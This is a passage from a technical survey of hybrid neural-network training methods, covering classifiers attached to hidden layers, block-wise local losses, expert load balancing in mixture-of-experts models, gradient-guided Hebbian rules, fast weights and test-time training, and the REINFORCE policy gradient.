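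Guo, Eltawil and colleagues (2022), in *BackLink*, split image classifiers into modules and gave each module its own small classifier, which tries to name the image from that module's output. A neuron i in a module's last layer then has the error

δᵢ = φ′(zᵢ) [α Σₘ aₘᵢ δₘ + (1 − α) Σₖ wₖᵢ δₖ].

The first sum runs over the outputs m of the module's own classifier, which neuron i connects to through the weights aₘᵢ. The second runs over the neurons k of the next layer, as in ordinary backpropagation. α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two sums.

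Setting α to 1 isolates the modules, so each learns only from its own classifier. Setting it to 0 leaves only the error passed back from the next module's classifier. BackLink stops this error after a set number of layers, at most the length of one module, so only the last two modules receive any error from the final loss, whereas ordinary backpropagation carries that error through the whole network.

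In the two-neuron network, the final output is h₁ − h₂ and the layer's readout is the average of h₁ and h₂, both with a target of 1. At starting weights of 0.5, the final loss gives the neurons errors of −1 and +1, and the layer's loss gives both −0.25. With α = 0.5, the combined errors are −0.625 and +0.375. A step of 0.1 then lowers the final loss from 0.5 to 0.405, compared with 0.32 when only the final loss is used. Here the mixture only slows learning, because the layer's loss depends on the sum of the weights and the final loss on their difference. In a larger network, the two objectives compete for the same neurons.

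### Classifiers attached to the middle of a network

*Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014) attached two small classifiers to middle layers of GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network that won the 2014 ImageNet competition and was deep for its time. During training, each classifier's loss was multiplied by 0.3 and added to the final loss. The extra losses were meant to keep gradients from fading before they reached the lower layers, make the features there more useful and reduce overfitting. The classifiers were removed after training.

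A year later, Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, found that only the last of these hopes was borne out. Networks with and without the side classifiers learned almost identically until both were accurate, and then those with side classifiers reached a slightly higher final accuracy. Removing the lower side classifier did no harm. According to *Interflow* (2021), the total gain in GoogLeNet was only about 0.5% on ImageNet.

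Lee, Xie and colleagues (2014), in *Deeply-Supervised Nets*, attached a classifier to every hidden layer. Leaving out the penalties on the classifiers' weights, their objective is

L = L_final + Σₗ αₗ [Lₗ − θ]₊,

where Lₗ is the loss at hidden layer l and the bracket counts as zero when it is negative. Once the loss at a hidden layer falls to the threshold θ, it no longer contributes. That layer then learns only from the final loss and from the losses of any hidden layers above it that are still over the threshold. Lee and colleagues could also shrink the weights αₗ over time. On handwritten digits, the method cut the error from 0.50% to 0.39%.

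*Beyond the Final Layer* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective on this work, notes that other techniques later made deep networks easier to train, including batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activity, and residual connections, which let signals skip layers. Losses at hidden layers remained common in object detection, medical image segmentation, and networks that can answer early from a middle layer. However, *Dynamic Hierarchical Mimicking Towards Consistent Optimization Objectives* (2020) warns that attaching simple classifiers to the hidden layers of very deep networks may lower accuracy.

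### Training layers without the final loss

Other researchers dropped the error signal from higher layers, hoping to save memory and let layers learn at the same time. In *Deep supervised learning using local errors*, Mostafa, Ramesh and Cauwenberghs (2017) gave each layer a classifier with fixed random weights, which a chip could regenerate from a stored seed instead of keeping in memory. The method beat feedback alignment on three small image tasks and came close to backpropagation.

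Nøkland and Eidnes gave each layer two losses. One came from a classifier, and the other compared pairs of images, training the layer to respond similarly to images of the same class and differently to images of different classes. On CIFAR-10, their largest network had an error of 3.97%, compared with 5.02% for backpropagation. The classifier loss alone gave 7.37%, so layer-level training beat backpropagation only when it included the pairwise loss. But they chose the network and its settings to suit the combined layer-level loss, ran each experiment once and used only small image datasets. Most later methods isolate blocks of several layers instead of single layers.

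### What the early layers throw away

In *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021) investigated why networks perform worse when their modules are trained in isolation. They split a 32-layer network into modules, trained each with its own simple classifier, and passed no error signals between them. On CIFAR-10, the error rate rose from 7.37% with ordinary training to 10.30% with two modules, 16.07% with four and 24.59% with sixteen.

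They then froze the networks and trained a new linear classifier on each layer's activity. The early layers of the isolated networks did better than those of the ordinary network. But the later modules of the isolated networks hardly improved on their early layers, while the ordinary network kept improving up to its last layer and overtook them.

To find out why, Wang and colleagues tested how well a separate network could reconstruct the image from each layer's activity, and how well another could identify the image's class. The ordinary network gradually lost detail about the image but kept the information about its class. In the isolated networks, the first few modules lost both. Adding layers to the isolated networks, so that they used as much computation as a better method, helped only slightly.

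Training a module on its own loss can make it discard information that later modules need. Suppose the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two features, A and B, is present, and each is present half the time, independently. A third feature, C, matches the answer 90% of the time. The first module can pass on only two of the three features, and its own classifier is linear. That classifier is right at most 75% of the time with A and B but 90% of the time with C, so the module keeps C and drops A or B. Later modules then can't do better than 90%, because they would need both A and B. Training on the final loss would keep A and B, since later layers can combine them and always be right.

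As a remedy, Wang and colleagues added another layer-level loss, which rewards each module for keeping enough information to reconstruct the image. With sixteen modules, it reduced the error from 24.59% to 12.75%. Early modules worked best when classification was given little weight.

Moon and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models and called it "representation myopia". In a model with four blocks, the later blocks barely improved on the first block's prediction of the next token. They therefore trained the first block to predict the token after next as well. In the model with 400 million weights, this narrowed the gap to ordinary training from 0.075 to 0.062 in loss per token. When every block except the last had to do the same, the gap grew to 0.086. They suggest that a vaguer, longer-range target helps only while many layers remain to use the information the block has kept.

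Choosing an objective that preserves the right information is difficult. Moon and colleagues also tried a contrastive loss, which trains a block to pick out the true continuation from among false ones. In a smaller two-block model, this loss widened the gap from 0.028 to 0.154, because the blocks could satisfy it by recognising a token's position and source document.

### How much error from above is enough

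The BackLink experiments measure this directly by varying how far the next module's error travels. They split a 32-layer network into four modules, each with four units of two convolutional layers. On CIFAR-10, with side classifiers somewhat larger than Wang and colleagues' simple ones, the error was 10.61% for isolated modules and 6.94% for full backpropagation.

| Units that the next module's error reaches | Test error | Share of the gap closed |
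|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.61% | 0% |
| 1 | 9.65% | 26% |
| 2 | 8.66% | 53% |
| 3 | 7.95% | 72% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 83% |

So an error that crosses a single boundary recovers most of the lost performance, even though it comes from the next module's classifier and not from the output. But with sixteen modules of one unit each, it closed only about a third of the gap. Guo and colleagues tuned α separately for each network and task, so these results are for the best mixture they found. In a 110-layer network, the method saved up to 79% of backpropagation's memory, only slightly less than the 81% saved by isolated modules.

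*LocalProp* (Grigore, Georgescu and Ionescu, 2026) reports the same pattern in a 12-block vision transformer. Each block first learned without labels, by predicting features of hidden parts of an image, and then from its own classifier. Trained one block at a time, the network reached 37.1% accuracy on ImageNet, against 76.9% for full backpropagation. On CIFAR-10 it reached 76.7%, but training four blocks jointly raised this to 86.2%, close to backpropagation's 87.3%.

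LocalProp also uses the final loss without a backward pass. It silences one attention head at a time, measures how much the final loss rises, and removes the heads that matter least. A short round of block-level training then repairs the damage. Each head's trial gives a single number, as each attempt does in the noise-based methods.

Blocks can also get information about later layers without receiving error from them. Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MAN++*, continually blend the weights of the next block's first layer into each block's side classifier, so that the block learns to produce features the next one uses. *Scaling Supervised Local Learning with Augmented Auxiliary Networks* (2024) builds the side networks from selected later layers. This method matched backpropagation's accuracy with side networks of at most six layers, and used 32.4% less memory in one ImageNet test.

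| Method | What a block receives from later blocks | Network and task | Block-wise | Ordinary training | Memory saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction loss, 2 modules (Wang and colleagues) | Nothing | 101-layer residual network, ImageNet accuracy | 78.15% | 77.97% | 38.8% |
| MAN++, 4 blocks (Su and colleagues) | Weights of the next block's first layer | 101-layer residual network, ImageNet accuracy | 78.34% | 77.97% | 44.5% |
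| LocalProp, 4 blocks trained jointly (Grigore and colleagues) | Error from within the group of four | Small vision transformer, CIFAR-10 accuracy | 86.2% | 87.3% | 58% |
| Two-token objective, 4 blocks (Moon and colleagues) | Nothing | 400-million-weight language model, loss per token | 2.480 | 2.418 | 46% |

The two ImageNet results beat backpropagation only by small margins. Su and colleagues report the same accuracy and memory use for ordinary training as Wang and colleagues did in 2021, so they probably reused the old baseline. Their vision transformer results are even weaker evidence. With ordinary training, the largest model had a higher error (39.18%) than the smallest (35.59%), which suggests that the baselines were badly trained.

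Language models do slightly worse with block-wise training. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) describes a small byte-level model with three blocks, each of which learns to clean up a noisy version of the next byte's representation. The model's loss was 1.359, about 3% higher than that of a model trained end to end.

If the only goal is to save memory, checkpointing can do so while keeping the exact gradient. In Wang and colleagues' comparison on a 110-layer network, checkpointing saved 58% of the memory, took 27.5% more time and left the error at 6.50%. Their method with three modules saved 55%, took 7.5% more time and had an error of 6.74%.

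Some methods that look purely layer-level also use a global error signal. *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling* (2026) describes a fully connected network in which each layer has its own Forward-Forward loss. A classifier takes input from most of the hidden layers and sends its error back through them, so these layers learn from both their own losses and the classifier's error.

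### Representation alignment in image generators

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, and their usual loss measures how well the network's output does this. In 2024 Sihyun Yu, Saining Xie and colleagues added a loss at a middle layer, called REPA, for representation alignment. Xie had also worked on deeply supervised networks ten years earlier. In their main model, a transformer with 28 blocks, it works like this:

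1. The transformer processes a noisy image, while DINOv2, an image-recognition network that is already trained, processes the clean one.
2. A small extra network converts the activity after the eighth block into DINOv2's format, patch by patch.
3. The alignment loss rewards similarity between the two. Training multiplies it by 0.5 and adds it to the denoising loss.

The first eight blocks therefore receive two errors, and the other twenty receive only the error from the output. The researchers measured image quality by Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, so lower is better. The model reached 7.9 after 400,000 training steps, whereas ordinary training had reached 8.3 after 7 million, 17.5 times as many.

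This result doesn't show that layer-level errors are inherently better, because DINOv2 was trained on 142 million images and the alignment loss brings in knowledge that the denoising loss lacks. The step counts also leave out the compute used to train DINOv2. Still, this case shows most clearly what a layer-level loss can add to a final loss, because the layer-level target comes from outside the task.

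Later versions changed when the alignment loss is applied and what it trains. HASTE, from 2025, switches the loss off partway through training because alignment speeds up learning early on but holds the model back later. The threshold in deeply supervised networks served the same purpose. REPA-E, from the same year, also trains the network that compresses images for the diffusion model. It sends the alignment error into the compressor but blocks the denoising error, which had made the results worse. REPA-E reports a 17-fold speed-up over REPA.

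### Keeping experts equally busy

Many large language models use mixture-of-experts layers. In each of these layers, a router scores a set of sub-networks, the experts, for every token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. Without correction, a few experts tend to get most of the tokens. Because an expert learns only from the tokens it processes, the others get little of the backpropagated error and remain poor choices.

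The usual remedy was a layer-level loss. Google's Switch Transformer (2021) adds a penalty at each of these layers, with a weight of 0.01. The penalty is lowest when the experts share the tokens equally. Too small a weight leaves the load uneven, but too large a weight makes the model worse because the penalty's gradient competes with that of the final loss.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights released in December 2024, handles most of the balancing outside the gradient. Each of its expert layers has 256 experts to choose from and uses eight per token. The router picks the experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ, where sᵢ is the score for expert i and bᵢ a bias. After every training step,

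- bᵢ falls by 0.001 if expert i received more tokens than average;
- bᵢ rises by 0.001 if it received fewer.

Suppose a token has a score of 0.52 for expert A and 0.50 for expert B, and only one of them can process it. If A stays overloaded and B underloaded, the difference between their biases shifts by 0.002 per step, so after eleven steps the token goes to B. The bias affects only which expert is chosen, and the weight on B's output still depends on its score of 0.50.

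In tests that DeepSeek's researchers published in 2024, the rule improved quality slightly compared with a balancing loss, lowering perplexity from 9.56 to 9.50 in a model with 1 billion weights and from 7.97 to 7.92 in one with 3 billion. It also spread the tokens much more evenly across the experts. DeepSeek-V3 kept a balancing loss with a weight of 0.0001 to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text, so its expert layers still receive two error signals.

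DeepSeek-V3 also learns to predict the token after next. Moon and colleagues moved this objective into the middle of their network, but DeepSeek-V3 applies it above the last layer. *A Comprehensive Review on Deep Supervision* (2022) does not count several losses at the final layer as deep supervision, and by the same logic such losses do not combine signals of different origin.

The Chinese company Zhipu adopted the bias rule for its GLM-4.5 model in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish how they train their strongest models, so outsiders cannot tell how common these techniques are among the leading systems of 2026.

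### Whether these count as mixed signals

Etter's remark about AI models is too strong if it is about where errors originate. Object detectors, image generators and mixture-of-experts language models all add layer-level losses to a final loss. In most of them, though, the layer-level losses are a minor addition because they have a small weight, reach only some layers, or stop partway through training.

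If Etter meant a broadcast number combined with neuron-specific errors, side classifiers and REPA do not qualify, because their final and layer-level errors both differ from neuron to neuron. DeepSeek's bias comes closer, because it is a single number for an expert of about 44 million weights, and it helps decide which tokens, and so which backpropagated errors, reach them. It works like a neuromodulator that controls when synapses can change, but it depends only on how heavily the expert was used, whereas dopamine also reflects how good the outcome was.

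## Local plasticity steered by a global error

DeepSeek's bias affects which tokens an expert learns from, but backpropagation still computes every weight change. In other hybrids, a local rule computes each change from the activity of the two connected neurons, and an error from the final loss directs that rule. The error can set the direction of each change during training, or it can be used earlier to train the network so that its local rule will later store something useful.

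### A Hebbian step in the gradient's direction

Hebb's rule has two well-known faults. A stronger weight makes the receiving neuron more active, which strengthens the weight further, so weights grow without limit. Neurons with the same input also tend to learn the same thing. Hua, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hebbian Learning with Global Direction*, correct both faults before they add a global error. For the first they use Oja's rule,

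Δw = ηh(x − hw),

with x and h as in Hebb's rule. The subtracted term grows with the weight. With a single input of 1, so that h = w, growth stops when the weight reaches 1.

For the second fault they make the neurons in a layer compete. Neuron i gets a share uᵢ, which is the softmax of the layer's activities after division by a constant τ. A smaller τ makes the competition sharper. With τ = 1, two neurons with activities of 2 and 0 get shares of 88% and 12%. The share replaces the first h in Oja's rule, so the local change is

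cᵢⱼ = uᵢ(xⱼ − hᵢwᵢⱼ).

Their method, Global-guided Hebbian Learning, then takes three steps for each batch of images:

1. The forward pass gives every neuron's activity, and from this the local change c for every weight.
2. A backward pass computes the slope of the final loss for every weight.
3. Each weight moves by the size of c, in the direction that lowers the loss.

As a formula, the last step is

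Δwᵢⱼ = −η sign(∂L/∂wᵢⱼ) |cᵢⱼ|.

The published formula and algorithm have no minus sign, presumably by mistake, so they would move every weight in the direction that increases the loss. In the two-neuron network with weights of 0.5, both neurons have a share of 0.5, and both local changes are 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375. The slopes are −1 and +1. With the minus sign and a learning rate of 0.1, the weights become 0.5375 and 0.4625, and the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.428. Without it, the loss rises to 0.578.

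The sign of the change Hebb's rule would have made to a weight has no effect here. To a first approximation, a step changes the loss by −η Σ |∂L/∂wᵢⱼ| |cᵢⱼ|, which is never positive. Small steps would therefore lower the loss whatever their sizes, as long as the signs are right. A drawback is that the steps do not shrink with the error. In the two-neuron network, the output passes its target after 17 steps and then jumps back and forth by about 0.04 per step, unless the learning rate falls.

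#### Results on images

The table gives the ImageNet accuracy of three kinds of training. The methods in the first two rows, SoftHebb and HPCA, are purely Hebbian.

| Network | Purely Hebbian | Hebbian size, gradient's sign | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHebb, 3 convolutional layers | 26.08% | 53.71% | 58.84% |
| FastHebb, 4 convolutional layers | 19.42% | 50.80% | 56.64% |
| VGG-16 | | 65.58% | 71.50% |
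| ResNet-18 | | 65.78% | 69.57% |
| ResNet-50 | | 73.14% | 75.99% |

Using the sign of the gradient at least doubles SoftHebb's accuracy, but the hybrid stays 3 to 6 percentage points behind backpropagation. On the easier CIFAR-10, the DeepHebb network reaches 86.41%, against 86.98% for backpropagation.

Hua and colleagues also trained residual networks with 20 to 1,202 layers on CIFAR-10, and accuracy stayed between 86.7% and 87.2%. They present this as evidence that the method scales with depth, but give no backpropagation results for these networks. Kaiming He and colleagues, who introduced residual networks in 2015, reported 91.25% with 20 layers and 93.57% with 110 using backpropagation. So the hybrid can train very deep networks, but it gains almost nothing from the extra layers.

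#### What the sign costs

The method was proposed partly because backpropagation is computationally demanding and biologically implausible. But computing the sign of each weight's gradient still takes a complete backward pass, which needs stored activity and matched weights, and the method then discards the gradients' magnitudes. Daryanavard and Porr's sign and relevance learning at least passes only signs between neurons.

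The sign is also specific to each weight, not broadcast to all of them. Hua and colleagues compare it with neuromodulators that reverse plasticity in brain slices, but in those experiments one chemical reversed the change at all the synapses under study. For a single image, one sign per neuron would be enough if the inputs are never negative. The slope for a weight is δᵢxⱼ, so all the active synapses of a neuron would share the sign of its error δᵢ, which a dendrite could plausibly carry. But the method takes the sign only after adding the slopes over a whole batch, so two synapses on one neuron can get opposite signs.

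#### What the Hebbian part adds

To test whether the local rule matters, the researchers gave every weight a step of the same size and kept only the gradient's sign. Accuracy fell from 86.41% to 81.01% in the DeepHebb network and from 86.72% to 63.22% in the 20-layer residual network. These drops are large, but the baseline is weak because it leaves out momentum, which averages the gradient over recent steps, and the other corrections that practical sign-based methods use. Adam, whose steps also depend little on the gradient's size, would have been a stronger baseline.

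The ablation also doesn't show whether the *Hebbian* sizes help or whether any varied sizes would. When weights are small, the local change is roughly uᵢxⱼ and the gradient is δᵢxⱼ, where uᵢ is the neuron's share in the competition and δᵢ is its error. So the rule keeps the gradient's dependence on the input but replaces the size of the neuron's error with the neuron's share. Shuffling the shares among the neurons would show whether the competition contributes anything.

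Jiménez Nimmo and Mondragón (2025), in *Advancing the Biological Plausibility and Efficacy of Hebbian Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained three convolutional layers with Hebbian rules and no global error, and used an error only to train the final classifier. The network reached 75.2% on CIFAR-10, the same as when it was trained with backpropagation. This tie is probably due more to the short training than to Hebbian learning, because both versions had only 20 epochs, and backpropagation reached nearly 87% on a closely related three-layer network in experiments by Hua and colleagues.

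Knoblauch (2026), in *Supervised Hebbian learning in Deep Counterstream Associative Networks*, uses an error that is global in the neuroscientist's sense, a single dopamine-like number that reflects how wrong the output was. One wave of activity starts at the input and another at the correct output, and they meet in a hidden layer. Synapses there change by a Hebbian rule multiplied by the global error. The wave from the output takes the place of a neuron-specific error. The method does well on handwritten digits reduced to black and white, the only task Knoblauch tried.

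### Training the rule instead of the weights

A method that needs the gradient at every step can't learn once there are no more labels. Another family of hybrids uses backpropagation only during training, to shape how the network will change afterwards. Each connection has a slow weight, which stays fixed after training, and a fast weight, which a local rule keeps changing. The idea of fast weights goes back to the early 1990s, according to *Select-TTT* (2026).

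Miconi, Clune and Stanley (2018), in *Differentiable plasticity*, give each connection the total weight

wᵢⱼ + αᵢⱼHᵢⱼ,

where H is a running average of the product of the two neurons' activities:

Hᵢⱼ ← (1 − η)Hᵢⱼ + ηxⱼhᵢ.

H starts at zero in every episode, such as one memory test or one maze. At the end of the episode, the loss is backpropagated through every step, including the changes in H, and gradient descent adjusts w, α and η. By adjusting α, it determines where in the network the local rule operates. A connection with α = 0 never changes during an episode, while one with a large α changes a lot.

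Suppose a network has learned to turn drawings into two features, and its output layer is plastic with η = 0.1. It receives a drawing with features (1, 0) and the label A, then one with features (0, 1) and the label B. The trace from the first feature to A is now 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the trace from the second feature to B is 0.1. A new drawing with features (0.9, 0.3) gives A a score of 0.081 and B a score of 0.03, so the network outputs A. It learned both classes from one example each, without a backward pass.

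Miconi and colleagues found the largest gains from plasticity in a memory task. The network saw a few random patterns of 1s and −1s and had to complete one of them from half its elements. With patterns of 1,000 elements, a plastic network got fewer than 1% of the elements wrong after about 200 training episodes. An LSTM, a recurrent network with built-in memory cells, could not learn this task, so the researchers cut the patterns to 50 elements. The LSTM then needed 2,050 neurons and about 500,000 episodes, while a plastic network with 51 neurons needed about 2,000 episodes. But Hebbian networks are known to suit this task, and the plastic networks' advantage on other tasks was smaller.

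In a maze with a hidden reward, plastic networks also collected more reward than ordinary recurrent networks, but only when every connection had its own α. Networks with one α for all connections got stuck on a poor strategy, as the non-plastic ones did.

### A broadcast that the network computes

In differentiable plasticity, η is constant, so the network records everything at the same rate. Miconi, Rawal and colleagues (2020), in *Backpropamine*, replace it with a number M(t) that the network itself produces at each moment. In the fuller version, M(t) multiplies an eligibility trace E, as dopamine does in a three-factor rule:

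Hᵢⱼ ← Hᵢⱼ + M(t)Eᵢⱼ.

M(t) can be negative, so it can weaken connections as well as strengthen them. Unlike the dopamine signal in most models, it is not calculated with a prediction-error formula. The network receives the reward as an ordinary input, and backpropagation across many episodes shapes how M(t) responds to it.

In one task, which resembled an animal experiment, one of four random cues was the target in each episode, and the network had to work out which from rewards of +1 and −1. Networks with a modulator learned the task, but networks with unmodulated plasticity or no plasticity failed.

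The gains on language were small. In an LSTM with 4.8 million weights, perplexity on a standard news corpus fell from 104.26 to 103.80 with plasticity alone, to 102.65 with the modulator and to 102.48 with the eligibility trace. The last difference could be due to chance. The researchers kept the number of weights equal and tuned each version separately, so the comparison is fair, but these models are tiny by today's standards.

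In the language models, the broadcast signal M(t) is a single number for each layer, but a learned weight at each connection scales it. Its effect therefore differs between connections, much as synapses with different receptors respond differently to the same chemical. In early tests, one modulator per layer worked better than one for the whole network or one for each neuron.

### A spiking network with two kinds of learning

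Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Brain-inspired global-local learning incorporated with neuromorphic computing*, applied the two-part weight to spiking networks. The work appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2022; the figures here come from the preprint. The total weight is

w = w_GP + w_LP.

Backpropagation updates w_GP using the error at the output. A local rule updates w_LP using the activity of the two connected neurons. The rule's settings, such as its learning rate and threshold, are shared across a layer. Backpropagation also trains these settings, but on a separate schedule, because the researchers think of them as neuromodulators that evolve more slowly than synapses.

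On ordinary classification the local part adds little. With recordings from an event camera, which registers changes in brightness, it raised accuracy from 67.22% to 67.81% on a version of CIFAR-10. The differences are larger when the network has to cope with something that its training did not cover:

- **Few examples.** In Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters, the network sees one example each of five new characters and must recognise another drawing of one of them. Accuracy was 98.7% with both parts and 28.4% with backpropagation alone. With twenty characters it was 94.6% against 8.5%.
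- **Many tasks in a row.** The network learned fifty versions of digit recognition, each with the pixels shuffled differently. Backpropagation trained a random 3% of the connections for each task, and the local rule changed the others. Averaged over all fifty tasks, the hybrid beat the same network without the local rule, and the settings that it learned on the first 35 tasks still worked on the last 15.
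- **Damaged input.** When the researchers cropped the images or added noise after training on clean ones, the hybrid lost less accuracy, and its lead grew with the damage.

The few-shot baseline scores close to chance, which is 20% and 5%. It has nowhere to store the new labels, so the comparison shows that the task needs some kind of fast memory, but not that a Hebbian memory is the best kind.

The arrangement may suit hardware better than backpropagation alone, because only the few connections that learn from the output error need signals from other parts of a chip. The local rule can run where the weights are stored. Wu and colleagues ran trained networks on Tianjic, a chip designed at Tsinghua University, but they only simulated learning on it.

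### Learning while reading

Language models need a similar memory for the text they have read so far. A transformer stores a record of every earlier token and compares each new token with all of them, so the computation per token grows with the length of the text. A recurrent network does the same amount of computation for every token, but must compress the text into a state of fixed size. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes that state a set of fast weights W, which the layer trains as it processes the text.

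Each token x gives three vectors through learned matrices: a key k, a value v and a query q. The layer tries to predict the value from the key. Its loss is ‖Wk − v‖², and one step of gradient descent gives

ΔW = 2η(v − Wk)kᵀ.

The layer's output is then Wq. The change in W is 2η times the sending activity k times the error v − Wk, which is available in the layer. If a key of 1 and a value of 1 keep recurring and 2η is 0.5, W goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, levelling off at 1. Plain Hebbian learning, with the value as the receiving activity, would give 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and keep growing. Sun and colleagues prove that if the layer computes every slope at the starting weights of zero, which makes the rule Hebbian, it becomes linear attention, a known variant of the transformer's attention that needs less computation.

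One learning process is nested inside another. The inner one changes W at every token and starts again with each text. The outer one is ordinary training on next-token prediction, which adjusts the matrices that produce k, v and q by backpropagating through the inner updates. The inner loss is a layer-level loss, but the final loss trains its target, whereas researchers chose the targets for the layer-level losses in image classifiers, often badly. The layer therefore learns to store whatever later helps to predict the next word.

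In models with 125 million weights, improved linear attention had a perplexity of 15.23, and the finished test-time training layer had 11.09. The largest single reduction, 1.70, came from updating the gradients every 16 tokens instead of computing them all at the starting weights. A learned learning rate that depends on the token reduced perplexity by another 0.36. This rate works like the modulator in Backpropamine, except that it can't be negative.

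With 2,000 tokens of text, the new layers did about as well as transformers and Mamba, a leading recurrent design. With 8,000 or more, they beat Mamba. Extra text stopped helping Mamba after about 16,000 tokens, but the new layers kept improving up to 32,000. The more powerful version, in which the fast weights form a small two-layer network, was slow to run.

### Surprise and forgetting in Titans

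Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, build on the same loss and add two controls. Their memory M, a small network, changes by

Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ,  Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ.

They call the gradient ∇ℓ the surprise because it is large when the memory predicts the value badly. θₜ sets how strongly the current surprise counts, ηₜ sets how much of the earlier surprise carries over, and αₜ sets how much the memory forgets. The layer learns during outer training how to compute all three from the current token.

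Behrouz and colleagues argue that carrying surprise over helps the memory keep what follows a surprising event. But the carried-over term repeats the earlier change, so it strengthens the memory of the event and doesn't by itself store the tokens after it. The term still helps, since removing it raised perplexity from 27.01 to 28.98. Removing forgetting instead raised perplexity to 29.04.

The biggest gains came in a test that hides a piece of information in a long text. In its hardest version, with 16,000 tokens, the earlier test-time training layer found nothing, Titans' memory alone scored 80.6%, and the memory combined with attention scored 95.2%. The comparison did not include a transformer. *Titans Revisited* (2025) points out that the original paper came without code and left several design choices open, which made the results hard to check.

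Titans' rule is less local than Hebb's. When the memory has two or more layers, each update backpropagates an error through them, but not beyond the memory.

### What the fast weights should learn

By 2026, the main question had become which target the inner rule should use. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, add no new layer. They turn an existing matrix in each selected block of a pretrained transformer into fast weights, which change after every chunk of text by

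ΔW = ηVᵀZ,

where Z is the activity entering the matrix and V a set of target vectors. This is Hebb's rule with the target in place of the receiving activity.

Earlier methods derived the target from the current token. Suppose a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and, thousands of words later, "Ada" again. A target based on the current token links "Ada" to "Ada", which doesn't help predict the next token. Feng and colleagues take the target from the tokens that follow, so the fast weights link "Ada" to "Lovelace" and raise its score the next time "Ada" appears. They prove this for a simplified model and, in practice, learn the mixture of following tokens during training.

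They added fast weights to Qwen3-4B, an open model, and gave the modified model and an unchanged copy the same further training on about 35 billion tokens. On a benchmark of long texts, the model with fast weights was slightly less accurate than the copy at 4,000 tokens (96.1% versus 96.6%) but more accurate at every greater length. At 256,000 tokens, twice the length used in training, its accuracy was 43.9%, compared with 41.7% for the copy.

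*Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) takes the target from the same layer's activity at the next token, so it needs no extra network to construct one. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) keeps the inner rule but changes the outer objective so that training rewards later use of what the memory has stored. Select-TTT makes the updates depend on the query.

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) describes the method furthest from local learning. The model updates its weights by predicting the next token as it reads, so the inner loss is the same as the final loss. At 128,000 tokens, this turned the worst of the compared methods into the best, and the model ran 2.7 times as fast as one with full attention. A global error therefore works even in the inner loop, which suggests that the benefit comes from changing weights during reading and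 that a local rule mainly saves computation.

### Where the hybrids win

The table shows results for networks with fast weights, each against a close competitor.

| Hybrid | Test | With fast weights | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropamine, 24 million weights | Perplexity on news text | 61.44 | 62.48, same LSTM without plasticity |
| Wu and colleagues | Accuracy on event-camera gestures | 97.01% | 96.21%, same network with backpropagation alone |
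| Titans with attention, 760 million weights | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 18.61 | 19.88, best earlier hybrid of recurrence and attention |
| In-Place Test-Time Training, Qwen3-4B | Accuracy at 64,000 tokens | 78.7% | 74.3%, same model and training without fast weights |

The results in the table show that a network whose weights keep changing can beat one whose weights are fixed. They don't show that a local rule can replace backpropagation, which trained every network in the table. The advantage is clearest when the answer depends on something that appeared only after training, and small when the training data already cover the task. Global-guided Hebbian Learning, which uses the local rule for training, performs worse than backpropagation in every direct comparison.

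Other methods that adapt after training also compete with fast Hebbian weights. Given one example each of five new Omniglot characters, differentiable plasticity reached 98.3% accuracy. MAML, which prepares a network to adapt through a few ordinary gradient steps, reached 98.7%, and SNAIL, which uses attention over the examples, reached 99.07%. The plastic network needed only 320 extra weights on top of about 111,000. In language models, the advantage over attention is also efficiency, since the state stays the same size however long the text is.

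The fast weights also lose what they learn. Feng and colleagues reset them at the end of each document, and *ATLAS* (2025) prefers the name "test time memorization" to "test-time training" because no skill carries over once the memory is cleared. Making the changes last would require some signal to select which ones to copy into the slow weights. Backpropamine's modulator selects among its traces in a similar way, but the traces it keeps are lost when the episode ends.

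## Reinforcement learning, where one reward scales a backpropagated signal

In Backpropamine, the network produces its own modulating number. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the number is a reward from outside the network, and the training program multiplies it by a signal that backpropagation computes for each neuron. Neuroscientists would call the reward global and the backpropagated signal local. Many language models are now trained this way after learning to predict text.

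### The policy gradient

A policy gives each possible action a a probability π(a), and the network picks an action at random according to these probabilities. If action a earns the reward R(a), the average reward is

J = Σₐ π(a)R(a).

The reward usually arrives as a bare number with no slope to backpropagate. The probabilities come from the network, however, so they do have slopes. Since the slope of ln π(a) is the slope of π(a) divided by π(a),

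∂J/∂w = Σₐ R(a) ∂π(a)/∂w = Σₐ π(a)R(a) ∂ln π(a)/∂w.

The last expression is an average over the actions that the network takes. Trying one action and multiplying its reward by ∂ln π(a)/∂w therefore gives an estimate that is right on average. Subtracting a baseline b from every reward doesn't change this average, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and their slopes to 0. A baseline close to the expected reward does reduce the noise, as subtracting the expected loss did in the two-neuron network. The resulting update is the policy gradient:

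Δw = η(R − b) ∂ln π(a)/∂w.

Ronald Williams, who had helped to bring backpropagation to neural networks in 1986, named this family of rules REINFORCE. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, began with networks in which every neuron fires at random and receives the same reward. If neuron i fires with probability pᵢ, and yᵢ is 1 when it fires and 0 when it doesn't, the rule for a common type of neuron is

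Δwᵢⱼ = η(R − b)(yᵢ − pᵢ)xⱼ.

This is a three-factor rule that reinforces chance variation in each neuron's firing.

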